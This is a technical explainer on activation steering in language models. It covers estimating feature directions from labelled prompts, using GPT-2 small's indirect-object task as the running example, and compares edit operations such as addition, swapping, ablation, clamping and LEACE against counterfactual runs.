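# Steering language models with known feature directions: how closely edited outputs match counterfactual runs

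## What a feature direction, an edit and a counterfactual run are

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations while it runs. Activations are the vectors of numbers that the model computes for each piece of text at each stage between prompt and answer. More familiar methods rewrite the prompt or train the model further, but steering leaves the prompt and the trained weights unchanged. In a simple form of steering, a person adds one fixed vector to the activations. Braun (2025) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that this usually takes less data than further training and little extra computation.

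The vector often comes from examples that people have labelled, such as prompts with one name and prompts with another, or cheerful replies and gloomy ones. A perfect edit would make the model behave exactly as it would have if its input had carried the other name or tone. People can often check this by writing the other prompt, running the unedited model on it, and comparing the two outputs.

### From tokens to logits

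A transformer, the design behind most current language models, predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It first looks up a vector for each token in the prompt and adds information about the token's position. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector for each token the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Steering by addition is a natural thing to try because it changes the stream the same way the layers do, by adding a vector.

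Each layer has attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention heads move information between tokens. Each head weights the tokens so far by comparing a "query" vector from the receiving token with a "key" vector from each possible source token. It then reads from those tokens in proportion to their weights and writes the mixture into the receiving token's residual stream. The MLP transforms each token's vector separately. GPT-2 small, the old and much-studied OpenAI model used in most of the examples below, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and its residual stream is 768 numbers wide.

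Those 768 positions don't have to mean anything individually. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So researchers look for meaning in directions, which are combinations of positions.

After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. The logit difference between two candidate answers is one answer's logit minus the other's, and e (about 2.718) raised to this difference is the ratio of their probabilities.

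### Mary, John and the store

The running example is a grammar puzzle called indirect object identification, or IOI. The prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", and the next word should be "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to find out how GPT-2 small solves it. Over 100,000 such prompts, the mean logit difference between the right name and the wrong one was 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

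That result is weaker than it sounds. Probability is spread over the whole vocabulary, and the right name received only 49% on average. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) used similar prompts and found that the right name was more probable than the wrong one in about 99% of cases, but was the most probable token in only about 91%.

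Wang and colleagues traced most of the computation to 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice. Others, the S-inhibition heads, use this information to keep the last group, the name mover heads, from attending to the repeated name. The name mover heads then copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence, where it becomes the prediction.

Following this account, Makelov and colleagues describe each prompt by three attributes, meaning labelled properties that take one of several values:

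- the repeated name, or subject (John);
- the other name, or indirect object (Mary);
- the order, meaning which of the two comes first (here Mary).

This description leaves out the shop, the book and the phrasing, but such details can matter. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts with eight different objects. When the object was "the keys", the model failed on 42 of 45 prompts. With the other seven objects, it failed on 19 of 255. Comparing two runs on this task therefore requires holding the object fixed, even though it has nothing to do with the grammar.

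### Activations as sums

The usual justification for steering is the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that matters for editing, it holds that an activation is roughly an average plus one vector for each feature present. For the example prompt, at some chosen place in the model, that gives:

activation ≈ mean + **u**(other name = Mary) + **u**(repeated name = John) + **u**(order = Mary first)

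Each **u** is a feature direction. The full collection, with one vector for every value of every attribute, is a supervised feature dictionary. In this version, a vector is either in the sum at full size or absent, which suits all-or-nothing features such as names. A feature that varies in degree, such as sentiment, would need its vector multiplied by a number representing the amount present.

The evidence for this hypothesis is mixed. Researchers have found directions for sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and many other features, and moving activations along them changes the corresponding behaviour. But Engels and colleagues showed in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that some models represent days of the week and months of the year as circles, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use those circles for calendar arithmetic.

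The circular arrangement of the days is not much of a problem for a dictionary with one vector per value, because seven vectors can point to seven places in any arrangement. The circle does rule out a single "day" direction that would turn Monday into Tuesday as its strength increased. It would also matter if the points between the days had meaning, but *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) reports little evidence that they do, and favours seven separate spokes over a continuous ring. A dictionary depends instead on additivity, meaning that the vector for Monday has to be about the same whatever else is in the prompt.

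The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis holds that all features are linear directions, and the weak version holds that some are. Braun judges the strong version almost certainly false for transformer language models. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that the weak version can't be refuted, because a defender can reply to any counterexample that it was not one of the "some". They propose that a claim should name the model, the place inside it, the feature and the set of inputs. A claim such as "The other name contributes a fixed vector to the output of these heads in GPT-2 small, over these prompts" can be refuted.

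The word "direction" is also ambiguous. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) distinguishes a displacement, the step from one activation to another, from a readout, a set of weights that recovers a feature from an activation. Both are lists of 768 numbers, so it is easy to use one in place of the other, but they scale differently. If one axis of the space is stretched to twice its length, a displacement along it doubles, while the readout weight has to halve to give the same result. An edit needs a displacement, so weights that detect Mary very well may work poorly when added to or subtracted from an activation.

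### Swapping Mary for Mike

Suppose someone wants the model to treat the prompt as though it had been about Mike and John. To produce the edited run, they give the model the original sentence, which still names Mary, and pause at the output of the name mover heads on the final token. They subtract the vector for "other name = Mary" from that output, add the vector for "other name = Mike", and let the model finish.

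The counterfactual run leaves the model's internals unedited and changes the prompt instead, to "When Mike and John went to the store, John gave a book to". A fully successful edit would give every token in the vocabulary, including Mike, John and Mary, the same logit it gets in the counterfactual run.

Some of the gap arises because the mean and the three vectors add up only approximately to the activation, leaving a remainder. The edit replaces one vector but keeps the Mary prompt's remainder, while the real Mike activation has its own. The edited activation therefore differs from the real one by exactly the difference between the two remainders. The remainders cancel, making the edit exact, if they reflect only what the prompts share, such as the shop and the phrasing. This holds even where the three vectors describe the activation rather badly. Anything particular to Mary, or to Mary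 in combination with John, does not cancel.

The rest of the gap comes from editing one place and leaving the others alone. The residual stream above the word "Mary" still encodes Mary, and later heads can read it. To separate this effect from the first, researchers use patching, which copies the real activation from the Mike run into the Mary run at the same place. The patched run has the correct activation at that place and, like the edited run, leaves the other places alone.

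Makelov and colleagues measured the effects of edits on a different task. They took a small model trained on simple children's stories and gave it a story about a child who loves an animal and a sport, ending just after the word "both". They then changed the animal inside the model. The new animal scored highest among six candidate animals in 77.1% of cases with patching and 73% with an edit from a supervised dictionary. The edit should have left the sport unchanged and mostly did, with accuracy on the sport at 82.8%, compared with 85.5% without intervention.

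A successful edit can leave the model's answer unchanged. The S-inhibition heads carry information about John and about the order of the names, so Makelov and colleagues expected that replacing Mary with Mike there would not change the answer. An edit at that site that produced "Mike" would be suspicious.

### Whose features are they?

"Supervised" means that people chose the attribute and labelled the examples before anyone computed a vector. The main alternative is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns feature directions from activations without labels. It is trained to rebuild each activation accurately as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large set, with a penalty for using many at once. The SAE that Moghadasi and Ghaderi used on GPT-2 small has 24,576 features for a stream of 768 numbers.

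An SAE's features have no names, so someone, often another language model, has to guess what each one represents from the text that activates it. The guess can be badly wrong. In the IOI prompts with "the keys", the feature that best marked the failures had the published label "cryptographic keys". Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed this feature to test whether GPT-2 small had confused house keys with encryption and lost track of the names. Accuracy on those prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, so removing the feature did not fix the failures, whatever their cause.

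Supervised directions avoid the guessing, since "other name = Mary" means just that by construction. In this sense the feature is known. We much more rarely know that the model itself computes with the labelled variable. Lee and colleagues recount a well-known case from a model that learned the board game Othello from records of play. Linear readouts trained to tell black pieces from white ones were only 62 to 75% accurate, while readouts for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. The colour labels were correct, but the model did not keep track of the board in terms of colour.

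Makelov and colleagues call the choice of attributes a crucial modelling decision. They found that an equally natural-looking alternative set (the first, second and third name in the sentence) approximated the model's behaviour badly. A dictionary could also hold one vector for every complete combination of names and order. It would describe each activation almost perfectly but be useless for editing, because changing any one attribute would mean replacing the whole vector.

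### Control and explanation

Some people make edits to control a model, for example to get a politer reply or the name Mike. Others make them as experiments, to get evidence about how the model works. An edit has to meet a considerably higher standard to serve as evidence than to control the model.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain this with a ladder of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For a model that refuses harmful requests, the question on the lowest rung is whether some activation predicts refusal. On the middle rung, it is whether changing the activation changes how often the model refuses. On the top rung, it is whether that change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it actually complied with. (This "counterfactual" keeps the prompt and alters the model's internals, whereas a counterfactual run in this report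 alters the prompt.) Steering experiments belong on the middle rung. They show that a vector can be used to change the model's behavior, but not that the model has an internal variable for refusal that the vector picks out, since the vector may mix several concepts, be one of many that work, or act through a route that the model does not normally use. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their methods supported.

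Some gap between the edited and counterfactual runs may be tolerable when the goal is control. If an edit makes "Mike" far more probable than the real Mike prompt does, someone who only wanted "Mike" can accept that, as long as nothing else went wrong. The gap matters more when the goal is to explain the model, because the vector may be raising the probability of the answer directly instead of changing which name the model has stored. I think this is the main reason to do a counterfactual run even when the output already looks right.

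Even a perfect match would not settle which dictionary of features is right. Makelov and colleagues describe a rival dictionary in which each name is the sum of two vectors, a large one for the name's usual gender and a small correction for the particular name. Swapping Mary for Mike replaces both vectors, but the total change to the activation is the same as with the original dictionary, so comparing full swaps cannot distinguish the two. That would take an edit that changes only one of the vectors, such as the one for gender.

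## Estimating a feature direction from labelled examples

Replacing Mary with Mike requires a vector for each name. Researchers usually estimate these vectors by running the model on many labelled prompts, recording the activation at one place in each run, and comparing the averages for different labels. The computation takes a few lines of code, and most mistakes come from the choice of prompts or of where to record the activation.

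### Building the prompts

After choosing the attributes, researchers write prompts that combine their values evenly, so that no attribute predicts another. For IOI, that means giving every name about the same mix of partners, orders, shops and objects. Templates make this easy. Makelov and colleagues filled three templates from lists of 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places, and kept half of each list and one whole template for a test set. They computed their vectors from 20,000 prompts, which still left fewer than 200 for each value of "other name", and validated them on another 5,000.

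A vector for Mary should work in sentences that weren't used to estimate it, so testing it on unseen shops and templates is a good test. The method can't be tested on unseen names, because the dictionary has no entry for them.

Tone of voice is harder to balance. People usually write pairs, such as a cheerful and a gloomy answer to the same question, but the cheerful answers may also be longer or contain more exclamation marks.

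### Where to take the activation

Researchers mostly choose the layer by search. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) tested every layer on validation data and found that the best layer hardly varied between datasets (layer 13 in Llama-2-7b-Chat and layer 21 in Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat).

The choice of token from which a vector is taken can matter a great deal. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) compares tokens using the same model (Llama 3.1 8B), data and method. Steering towards moods worked about 73% of the time with vectors from the marker that opens the speaker's label, and 99% of the time with vectors from the marker that closes it. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) describes a bug in which reading at a fixed position often picked up padding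 or the end-of-text marker. Reading at the closing parenthesis after the chosen answer fixed it.

In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern behind such differences. They built vectors for 20 target behaviours, including mentioning cats, sounding angry and refusing, on three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A steered answer counted as a success if a judge model rated it as readable and showing the target behaviour. Steering succeeded 47.6% of the time on average with vectors from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, and 19.8% of the time with vectors averaged over answers that displayed it.

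Vectors taken just before the model answers worked better than vectors taken from the answer text. Vectors from emoji-filled answers still worked to some extent, and Ye and colleagues think this is because the model prepares the next emoji while writing the current one. To check, they tested tasks such as giving the antonym of a word, where the model has nothing left to prepare once it has answered. Vectors from before the answer again did far better. The success rates are the best over a grid of layers and strengths, so a single setting chosen in advance would probably do worse. But vectors from before the answer still did better than those from answer text when they chose the settings on separate questions.

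In IOI, the final "to" is already a place of this kind, because the model's next step is to produce the name.

### Averages and regression

With two values, the standard method is the difference in means, for which *Selective Steering* (2026) gives the formula:

**d** = (mean activation over cheerful prompts) − (mean activation over gloomy prompts)

Averaging the differences within matched pairs gives the same vector. Many people then rescale **d** to length 1 and choose the steering strength separately. This discards the original length, which is a useful first guess at how far an edit should move the activation to match a counterfactual run.

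An attribute with many values needs a vector for each. The mean feature for Mary is:

**u**(other name = Mary) = (mean activation over prompts where the other name is Mary) − (mean activation over all prompts)

In a swap from Mary to Mike, the overall mean cancels, so the edit adds the mean activation for Mike prompts minus the mean for Mary prompts. Makelov and colleagues found this method the most effective of those they tried on IOI. An attribute's vector does not depend on which other attributes someone labelled. With enough data, it also shrinks to zero if no linear classifier could recover the attribute from the activation.

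Least-squares regression fits all the vectors at once. It picks the set of **u** vectors that minimises this quantity, summed over the prompts:

‖activation − mean − **u**(other name) − **u**(repeated name) − **u**(order)‖²

Regression also computes Mary's vector by averaging over the Mary prompts, but it averages what remains after subtracting the fitted vectors for the other attributes. When the attributes are independent, regression and plain averaging give the same swaps apart from sampling noise. Makelov and colleagues recommend regression when the attributes are not independent.

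The two names in an IOI prompt must differ, so they are not quite independent. If Mary is the other name, Mary is never the repeated name. With about a hundred equally common names, this adds roughly −1% of the "repeated name = Mary" vector to the "other name = Mary" vector, which is small enough to ignore.

### When two features occur together

The leak can be much larger. Suppose 80 of 100 cheerful prompts contain exclamation marks, but only 20 of 100 gloomy ones do. Call cheerfulness A and exclamation marks B. Let A add the vector **a** to the activation, let B add **b**, and let **m** stand for everything else. The cheerful prompts then average **m** + **a** + 0.8**b**, and the gloomy ones **m** + 0.2**b**. The difference in means is:

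(**m** + **a** + 0.8**b**) − (**m** + 0.2**b**) = **a** + 0.6**b**

Adding this vector to a gloomy prompt's activation makes it cheerful but also moves it 60% of the way towards exclamation marks. More data won't remove this shift, because the 0.6 comes from the proportions in the labelled examples, not from noise. A counterfactual prompt that differed only in cheerfulness would not change the exclamation-mark feature, so the edited run cannot match the counterfactual run.

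Joint regression on both labels removes the leak. There are four kinds of prompt:

| | B present | B absent |
|---|---|---|
| A present | 80 prompts, mean **m** + **a** + **b** | 20 prompts, mean **m** + **a** |
| A absent | 20 prompts, mean **m** + **b** | 80 prompts, mean **m** |

Moving from the bottom row to the top adds exactly **a** in either column, so the regression recovers **a** even when the counts are uneven, but it needs more prompts to reach a given precision. If 80% of cheerful prompts and 20% of gloomy ones have an exclamation mark, it needs about 1.6 times as many as a balanced set would. At 99% and 1%, it needs about 25 times as many. If every cheerful prompt had an exclamation mark and no gloomy one did, no method could separate the effect of tone from that of punctuation.

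Regression fails when the features interact. Suppose a prompt that is both cheerful and full of exclamation marks gets an extra vector **c**, perhaps for excitement. Cheerfulness then adds **a** + **c** to prompts with exclamation marks (left column) and **a** to prompts without them (right column). A regression with one vector per feature gives a single estimate for cheerfulness. With these counts the estimate is **a** + 0.5**c**, which is off by 0.5**c** for every prompt. Balancing the prompts gives the same estimate.

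When features interact, using a separate vector for each combination that matters can capture the interaction, but it makes the dictionary bigger. Makelov and colleagues tried this for names and order, giving each name one vector for coming first and another for coming second. The simpler dictionary, which has separate vectors for name and order, accounted for 91 to 100% of the variance in the larger one's reconstructions, depending on the type of head and activation. Name and order therefore interact very little in these heads. The comparison does not test whether the two names interact with each other.

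Regression also corrects only for labelled features. To look for unlabelled ones, *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) proposes pairing each positive activation with a similar negative one, training an SAE on the differences, and steering with each resulting component to observe its effect.

Matched control prompts can remove some unlabelled features without identifying them. Ye and colleagues wrote prompts that break off just before the word "dog", with earlier instructions and examples that make "dog" likely. They then subtracted the activation for the same ending without the instructions and examples. With averaged vectors on Gemma-2-9B, steering success was 86.3%, compared with 60.1% for ordinary subtraction of negative examples, and the other two models also improved. Because the control prompt omits the whole earlier conversation, the vector may also contain features that come from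 having such a conversation at all. This matters when the goal is to match a counterfactual prompt in which only the topic changes, though it hardly affects getting the model to mention dogs.

### Why probe weights make poor edits

A linear probe is trained to predict an attribute by multiplying each number in the activation by a weight and adding the results. An edit needs a displacement, and the probe's weights do not necessarily give the right one, though it is tempting to use them as the feature direction.

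Braun gives the formula for one common probe, linear discriminant analysis:

**w** ∝ Σ⁻¹(**μ**₊ − **μ**₋)

The bracketed term is the difference in means. Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the activation's entries vary together among prompts with the same label. Multiplying the difference in means by the inverse of Σ usually changes its direction.

In an example where an activation has just two numbers, cheerfulness adds 1 to the first and nothing to the second. Among prompts with the same label, both numbers have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, because something unrelated, such as the topic, moves them together. The difference in means is (1, 0), while the probe's weights are proportional to (1, −0.8). Subtracting 0.8 times the second number from the first cancels much of the topic's influence. The cheerful and gloomy averages are therefore 1.67 standard deviations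 apart along the probe's direction, compared with 1 along the difference in means. As an edit, though, adding (1, −0.8) would also lower the second number, which cheerfulness doesn't change.

A probe may predict a feature well even if the model doesn't represent or use that feature. Suppose the model in the exclamation-mark example does not represent cheerfulness, so **a** is zero. A probe that detected only exclamation marks would still label 80% of the prompts correctly, and would do as well on new prompts with the same imbalance. The difference in means has the same problem, since it would be 0.6**b**. In other cases the information is in the activation, but the later layers don't use it.

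### Learning a direction from counterfactual answers

Distributed alignment search (DAS) avoids part of this problem by training on what the model does after an edit. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, describe the procedure. A matrix W converts an activation **h** into new coordinates, and the researcher decides how many of those coordinates should hold the feature. To change Mary to Mike, DAS converts the activations from both runs, replaces the chosen coordinates of the Mary run with those of the Mike run, and converts back:

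edited activation = W⁻¹[(I − D)W**h**(Mary) + DW**h**(Mike)]

Here D keeps the chosen coordinates and I − D keeps the rest. The model then finishes the run. Training adjusts W and leaves the model's weights fixed. It minimises the average of −log p(counterfactual answer), which in this example means making "Mike" more probable. The score is the share of new prompt pairs for which the swap produces the right counterfactual answer.

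DAS therefore looks for directions that change the output, and it can use several dimensions for a feature that doesn't fit in one. It needs a known correct answer for every swap, so it suits names better than tones of voice. For GPT-2 small's residual stream, training can adjust nearly 590,000 entries in W, while a difference in means has no entries to adjust. A high score is weaker evidence for DAS than for a difference in means, because training adjusted those entries to raise that score. The search may have found a direction that only carries the answer's label, or a pathway that the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs.

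### Mislabelled and corrupted data

A feature direction estimated by averaging examples can tolerate some bad data. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) corrupted part of the training data for six behaviours, including power seeking and survival instinct, in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Each dataset had 800 training pairs and 200 test pairs. Steering mostly kept working until 10 to 20% of the training pairs were bad.

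Simple arithmetic explains much of what Anderson and colleagues saw. If 20% of the pairs have their labels swapped, those pairs contribute −**d** instead of **d**, so the average is 0.8**d** − 0.2**d** = 0.6**d**. With 40% swapped, only 0.2**d** is left. Replacing 20% of the pairs with random text leaves about 0.8**d**. Both kinds of error shorten the vector but barely change its direction, which Anderson and colleagues also measured.

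When label errors shorten the estimated direction, retuning the steering strength can make up for the lost length. An edit that swaps one name for another without rescaling the direction has no such correction, so it undershoots. Label errors are therefore one possible reason that an edited run moves in the right direction but not far enough.

Pairs that consistently illustrate some other behaviour do more harm. If 30% of the pairs give a different vector **e** instead of **d**, the average becomes 0.7**d** + 0.3**e**, which is about 23 degrees from **d** when the two vectors are at right angles and equal in length. In the experiments, steering with directions estimated from such data often induced the second behaviour too. The exclamation marks add an unwanted direction in the same way, but by accident.

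Anderson and colleagues could undo much of the damage with an estimator by Lee and Valiant, which gives less weight to points far from the centre of the data. The estimator was less dependable when the two behaviours had similar vectors, because it sometimes mistook the genuine examples for the outliers. Most of the other robust estimators they tried did little better than the plain mean. Using ten times as much data did not solve the problem either.

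### Different vectors with similar effects

Even clean data may not single out one direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that infinitely many vectors can have the same effect on the logits. A small edit **v** changes the logits by approximately J**v**, where J is a matrix of how strongly each logit responds to each number in the activation. If J**n** = 0 for some nonzero vector **n**, then adding any multiple of **n** to **v** gives approximately the same change in the logits.

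They then steered two chat models towards five traits, including formality and politeness. They computed the vectors in two ways, as the difference in means and as the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosine similarity between the two methods' vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means right angles and −1 means opposite directions. But when classifiers scored the steered text for the trait, the two methods' scores always differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

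This is weaker support for the theory than it looks. Two vectors would also score alike if neither had much effect. To estimate how many directions have no effect, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how activations varied over 200 prompts, but 200 prompts can reveal variation in at most 200 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. Their logit measurements also show clear differences, since adding a random vector of equal length at right angles to the steering vector shifted the logits again, by 54 to 105% as much as the steering vector had.

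Venkatesh and Kurapath find it reassuring that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the logits even more. But that replacement is about 1.41 times as large a change, so we would expect the smaller change to have about 0.71 times the effect based on length alone. The measured ratio on the Qwen model was 0.67 to 0.73.

Similar average behaviour does not show that two vectors do the same thing. Braun made vectors from seven styles of training prompt and found cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 between them. Their average effects were similar, and they tended to succeed on the same datasets. They agreed much less consistently on individual prompts, and for some pairs, one vector tended to work on the prompts where the other failed. Any of them can control average behaviour, but a claim to have found the model's politeness direction requires comparing the effects on individual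 prompts and on all the logits.

### Checks before use

The first check is whether the vector separates the labels on prompts that played no part in computing it. Projecting each held-out activation onto the vector gives one number per prompt, and the discriminability index measures how far apart the two groups lie:

d′ = |difference between the group averages| / √(average of the group variances)

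In Braun's 36 behaviour datasets, a higher d′ along the difference in means went with stronger and more reliable steering.

Held-out data matters most for probes, because a linear classifier with more dimensions than training points can almost always separate those points perfectly, even with random labels. Braun found that a probe fully separated the two groups even in datasets where they overlapped heavily along the difference in means, but he tested it on the same 1,000 activations he had trained it on, each with 4,096 dimensions. The held-out prompts should also break any correlation between the label and other properties of the training prompts, for example by including gloomy prompts with exclamation marks.

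Another easy check is how stable the vector is across samples of the data. Braun compared vectors from random subsets with the vector from all 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. These figures are inflated because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs, so comparing vectors from two separate halves of the data is a stricter test. A stable vector can still be wrong. When Braun put the same instruction in front of every positive example, the vector was nearly stable with as few as 10 pairs for most datasets, but it may partly reflect the wording of the instruction.

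Finally, the edit should beat a random vector of equal length added at the same place. The comparison should measure the intended change, such as the logit difference between Mike and Mary, because any large enough push changes the logits. Several random vectors are better than one, since a single vector may do well by chance. Even so, random vectors are fairly easy to beat, because activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random vector mostly misses the high-variance directions. A harder control is to shuffle the labels, recompute the difference in means and rescale it to the original length. The resulting vector still reflects how the prompts vary but has no systematic connection to the attribute.

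## Choosing the operation that adds, removes or swaps a feature

A feature direction specifies which way to move an activation, but not how far, or whether the distance should depend on the activation's starting point. The operation determines both, and each operation is in effect a guess at the activation a counterfactual prompt would produce.

The operations are easiest to compare along a single direction. Let **v** be a feature direction rescaled to length 1, so that the dot product **v**·**h** is the coordinate of an activation **h** along it. Suppose this coordinate has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 on prompts without the feature, and mean 5 and standard deviation 1 on prompts with it. Both kinds of prompt are equally common, so the overall mean is 3. The activation to edit comes from a prompt without the feature and has coordinate 1.5, slightly above the mean for its group.

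### Adding and swapping

Addition moves every activation by the same amount:

edited activation = **h** + α**d**

Here **d** is the difference in means, which has length 4 in the example, and α is the steering strength. At a strength of 1, the activation moves from 1.5 to 5.5. It was 0.5 above the average for prompts without the feature, and it is now 0.5 above the average for prompts with it. This is the right result if the feature adds a fixed vector and the rest of the prompt contributes the same as before.

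Adding a fixed amount is wrong for prompts that already have the feature. If the activation is already 5, adding 4 raises it to 9, which is four standard deviations above the average for prompts with the feature. The counterfactual prompt here is the original prompt, so the correct edit is to do nothing. Adding a cheerfulness vector to every reply causes this error in replies that would have been cheerful anyway.

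A swap avoids the overshoot by using the label of the current value:

edited activation = **h** − **u**(old value) + **u**(new value)

Measured from the overall average of 3, **u**(absent) is −2 and **u**(present) is +2. The activation at 1.5 moves to 1.5 + 2 + 2 = 5.5, as with addition. An activation at 5 with the label "present" stays at 5, because 5 − 2 + 2 = 5. The label is already known for IOI prompts because people wrote them, but in open-ended conversation someone has to guess it.

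An SAE has no vector labelled "Mary" to subtract. To compare SAEs with supervised dictionaries, Makelov and colleagues searched for SAE features to remove from the original prompt's activation and features to add from the counterfactual prompt's activation, so that the result came as close as possible to the counterfactual activation. They also tracked how many features changed and by how much, because replacing the whole activation would always produce a match. The search requires the counterfactual activation, so it is a way to test a dictionary rather than a substitute for the counterfactual run.

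### Why zero does not mean "absent"

To remove a feature, researchers often project it out. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, give the formula under the name directional ablation:

edited activation = **h** − (**v**·**h**)**v**

Projecting out **v** sets every activation's coordinate along **v** to 0. In the example, 0 is two standard deviations below the average for prompts that lack the feature, so few prompts would produce it. The error would be much worse if all the coordinates were 4 lower, so that prompts without the feature averaged −3 and prompts with it averaged 1. Projecting out would still give 0, which is now closer to the average for prompts with the feature, so the edit would add the feature instead of removing it.

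Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that nothing justifies treating zero as the absence of a behaviour. Typical activations are often far from zero, and the typical level of most behaviours is not "none". They measure the coordinate from a reference point instead, the average activation **m**₀ over prompts without the feature:

edited activation = **h** − (**v**·**h**)**v** + (**v**·**m**₀)**v** + α**d**

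In the example, α = 0 sets the coordinate to 1 and α = 1 sets it to 5. Without the reference term, the formula projects the feature out and then adds **d** back. At α = 1 this gives 4, which is too low by 1, the coordinate of the "absent" average.

Marshall and colleagues found that projecting out the feature direction was a far stronger intervention in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent language model, than in Llama 2. It made the recurrent model write nonsense, while the formula with the reference term gave coherent text. How much harm projecting out does therefore depends on where a model's ordinary activations lie, which is easy to check by computing the coordinate along the feature direction for some prompts that lack the feature.

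### Setting the coordinate to a fixed value

Clamping moves the coordinate to a chosen target t, wherever it started:

edited activation = **h** + (t − **v**·**h**)**v**

Setting the feature to t = 5 moves the activation at 1.5 to 5 and leaves an activation already at 5 unchanged. The edit represents a counterfactual prompt with a typical amount of the feature. But activations from real prompts with the feature vary around 5 with a standard deviation of 1, while the edited activations are all exactly 5. That may not matter when the feature is a name, but when it is tone of voice, the edit gives a mildly pleased reply and an ecstatic one the same amount of cheerfulness.

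Papers measure the target from different starting points, so their steering strengths are not interchangeable. The clamping formula in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) measures from zero, so a strength of 1 with the vector **d** gives a target of 4 in the example. Marshall and colleagues measure from the "absent" average and get 5 for the same strength and vector.

*Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues, 2026) compares adding with clamping in three text-to-speech models, which generate speech one token at a time. The paper derives the direction from recordings artificially sped up or slowed down, and uses the average over the original recordings as the neutral point to measure from. In none of the models did this average fall halfway between slow and fast, so the midpoint of the two extremes is a poor substitute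 for measuring the neutral average.

Addition and clamping used the same direction and strength to slow the speech drastically. In Qwen3-TTS, 92% of the outputs with addition never ended, and a speech recogniser's transcripts had a word error rate of 86%. With clamping, every output ended, and the error rate was 8.6%, compared with 6.6% for unedited speech. In the other two models, the error rates were 41% and 55% with addition, and 9% and 16% with clamping. At moderate speeds, the better operation depended on the model.

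Verdini and colleagues attribute the failures to feedback. The models generate each token using their own earlier output, so the effects of adding a fixed amount at each step accumulate. Clamping moves the feature only the remaining distance to its target value, so clamping twice has the same effect as clamping once. Text models also generate each token using their earlier output, so the same build-up could occur in long replies.

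Repeating an edit at every layer can also leave a persistent error. Nguyen and colleagues treat the layers as steps in time and show that addition and directional ablation both respond only to the current gap between the average activations of two sets of prompts. If later layers keep pushing the activation back, the gap shrinks but settles above zero. They prove this under simplifying conditions and observe it in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Basing the correction on accumulated past gaps as well removes the remaining gap. Because the gap is between averages, closing it does not ensure that any single prompt gets its own counterfactual activation.

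### Replacing the feature with the average

Researchers often test whether a model needs some information by mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over all prompts. Makelov and colleagues used this as a baseline for evaluating their dictionaries. They replaced each activation with the overall mean plus the remainder not captured by the dictionary, and compared the drop in performance with the drop from using the mean alone. If the two drops are about equal, the remainder contains little information relevant to the task.

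A gentler version replaces only the coordinate along **v** with its average over all prompts, which moves the activation in the example from 1.5 to 3. No single counterfactual prompt corresponds to this edit, because 3 is four standard deviations above the average for prompts without the feature and two below the average for prompts with it. The edit represents withholding information about whether the feature is present. Its result also depends on the mix of prompts. If 90% of them lacked the feature, the overall average would be 1.4, and the same operation would resemble removing the feature.

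### Linear guardedness and least-squares erasure

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) identified when linear predictors can't recover any information about a feature from activations. Activations "linearly guard" a label if no linear predictor of the label does better than a constant prediction under any convex loss function, such as cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. They proved that this holds exactly when examples with each label have the same mean activation or, equivalently, when every component of the activation has zero covariance with the label.

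One half of the proof shows that a linear predictor can't beat a constant if all the groups share one mean. The predictor's average output over a group equals its output at the group's mean, so this average is the same for every group. With a convex loss, variation around that average can't lower the expected loss.

Many edits would make the group means equal, including setting every activation to zero. LEACE, the method in the paper, is the one with the smallest average squared change among affine maps, meaning maps that multiply the activation by a matrix and add a constant vector. It assumes only that the activations have finite variances. Its general formula is:

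edited activation = **h** − W⁺PW(**h** − **m**)

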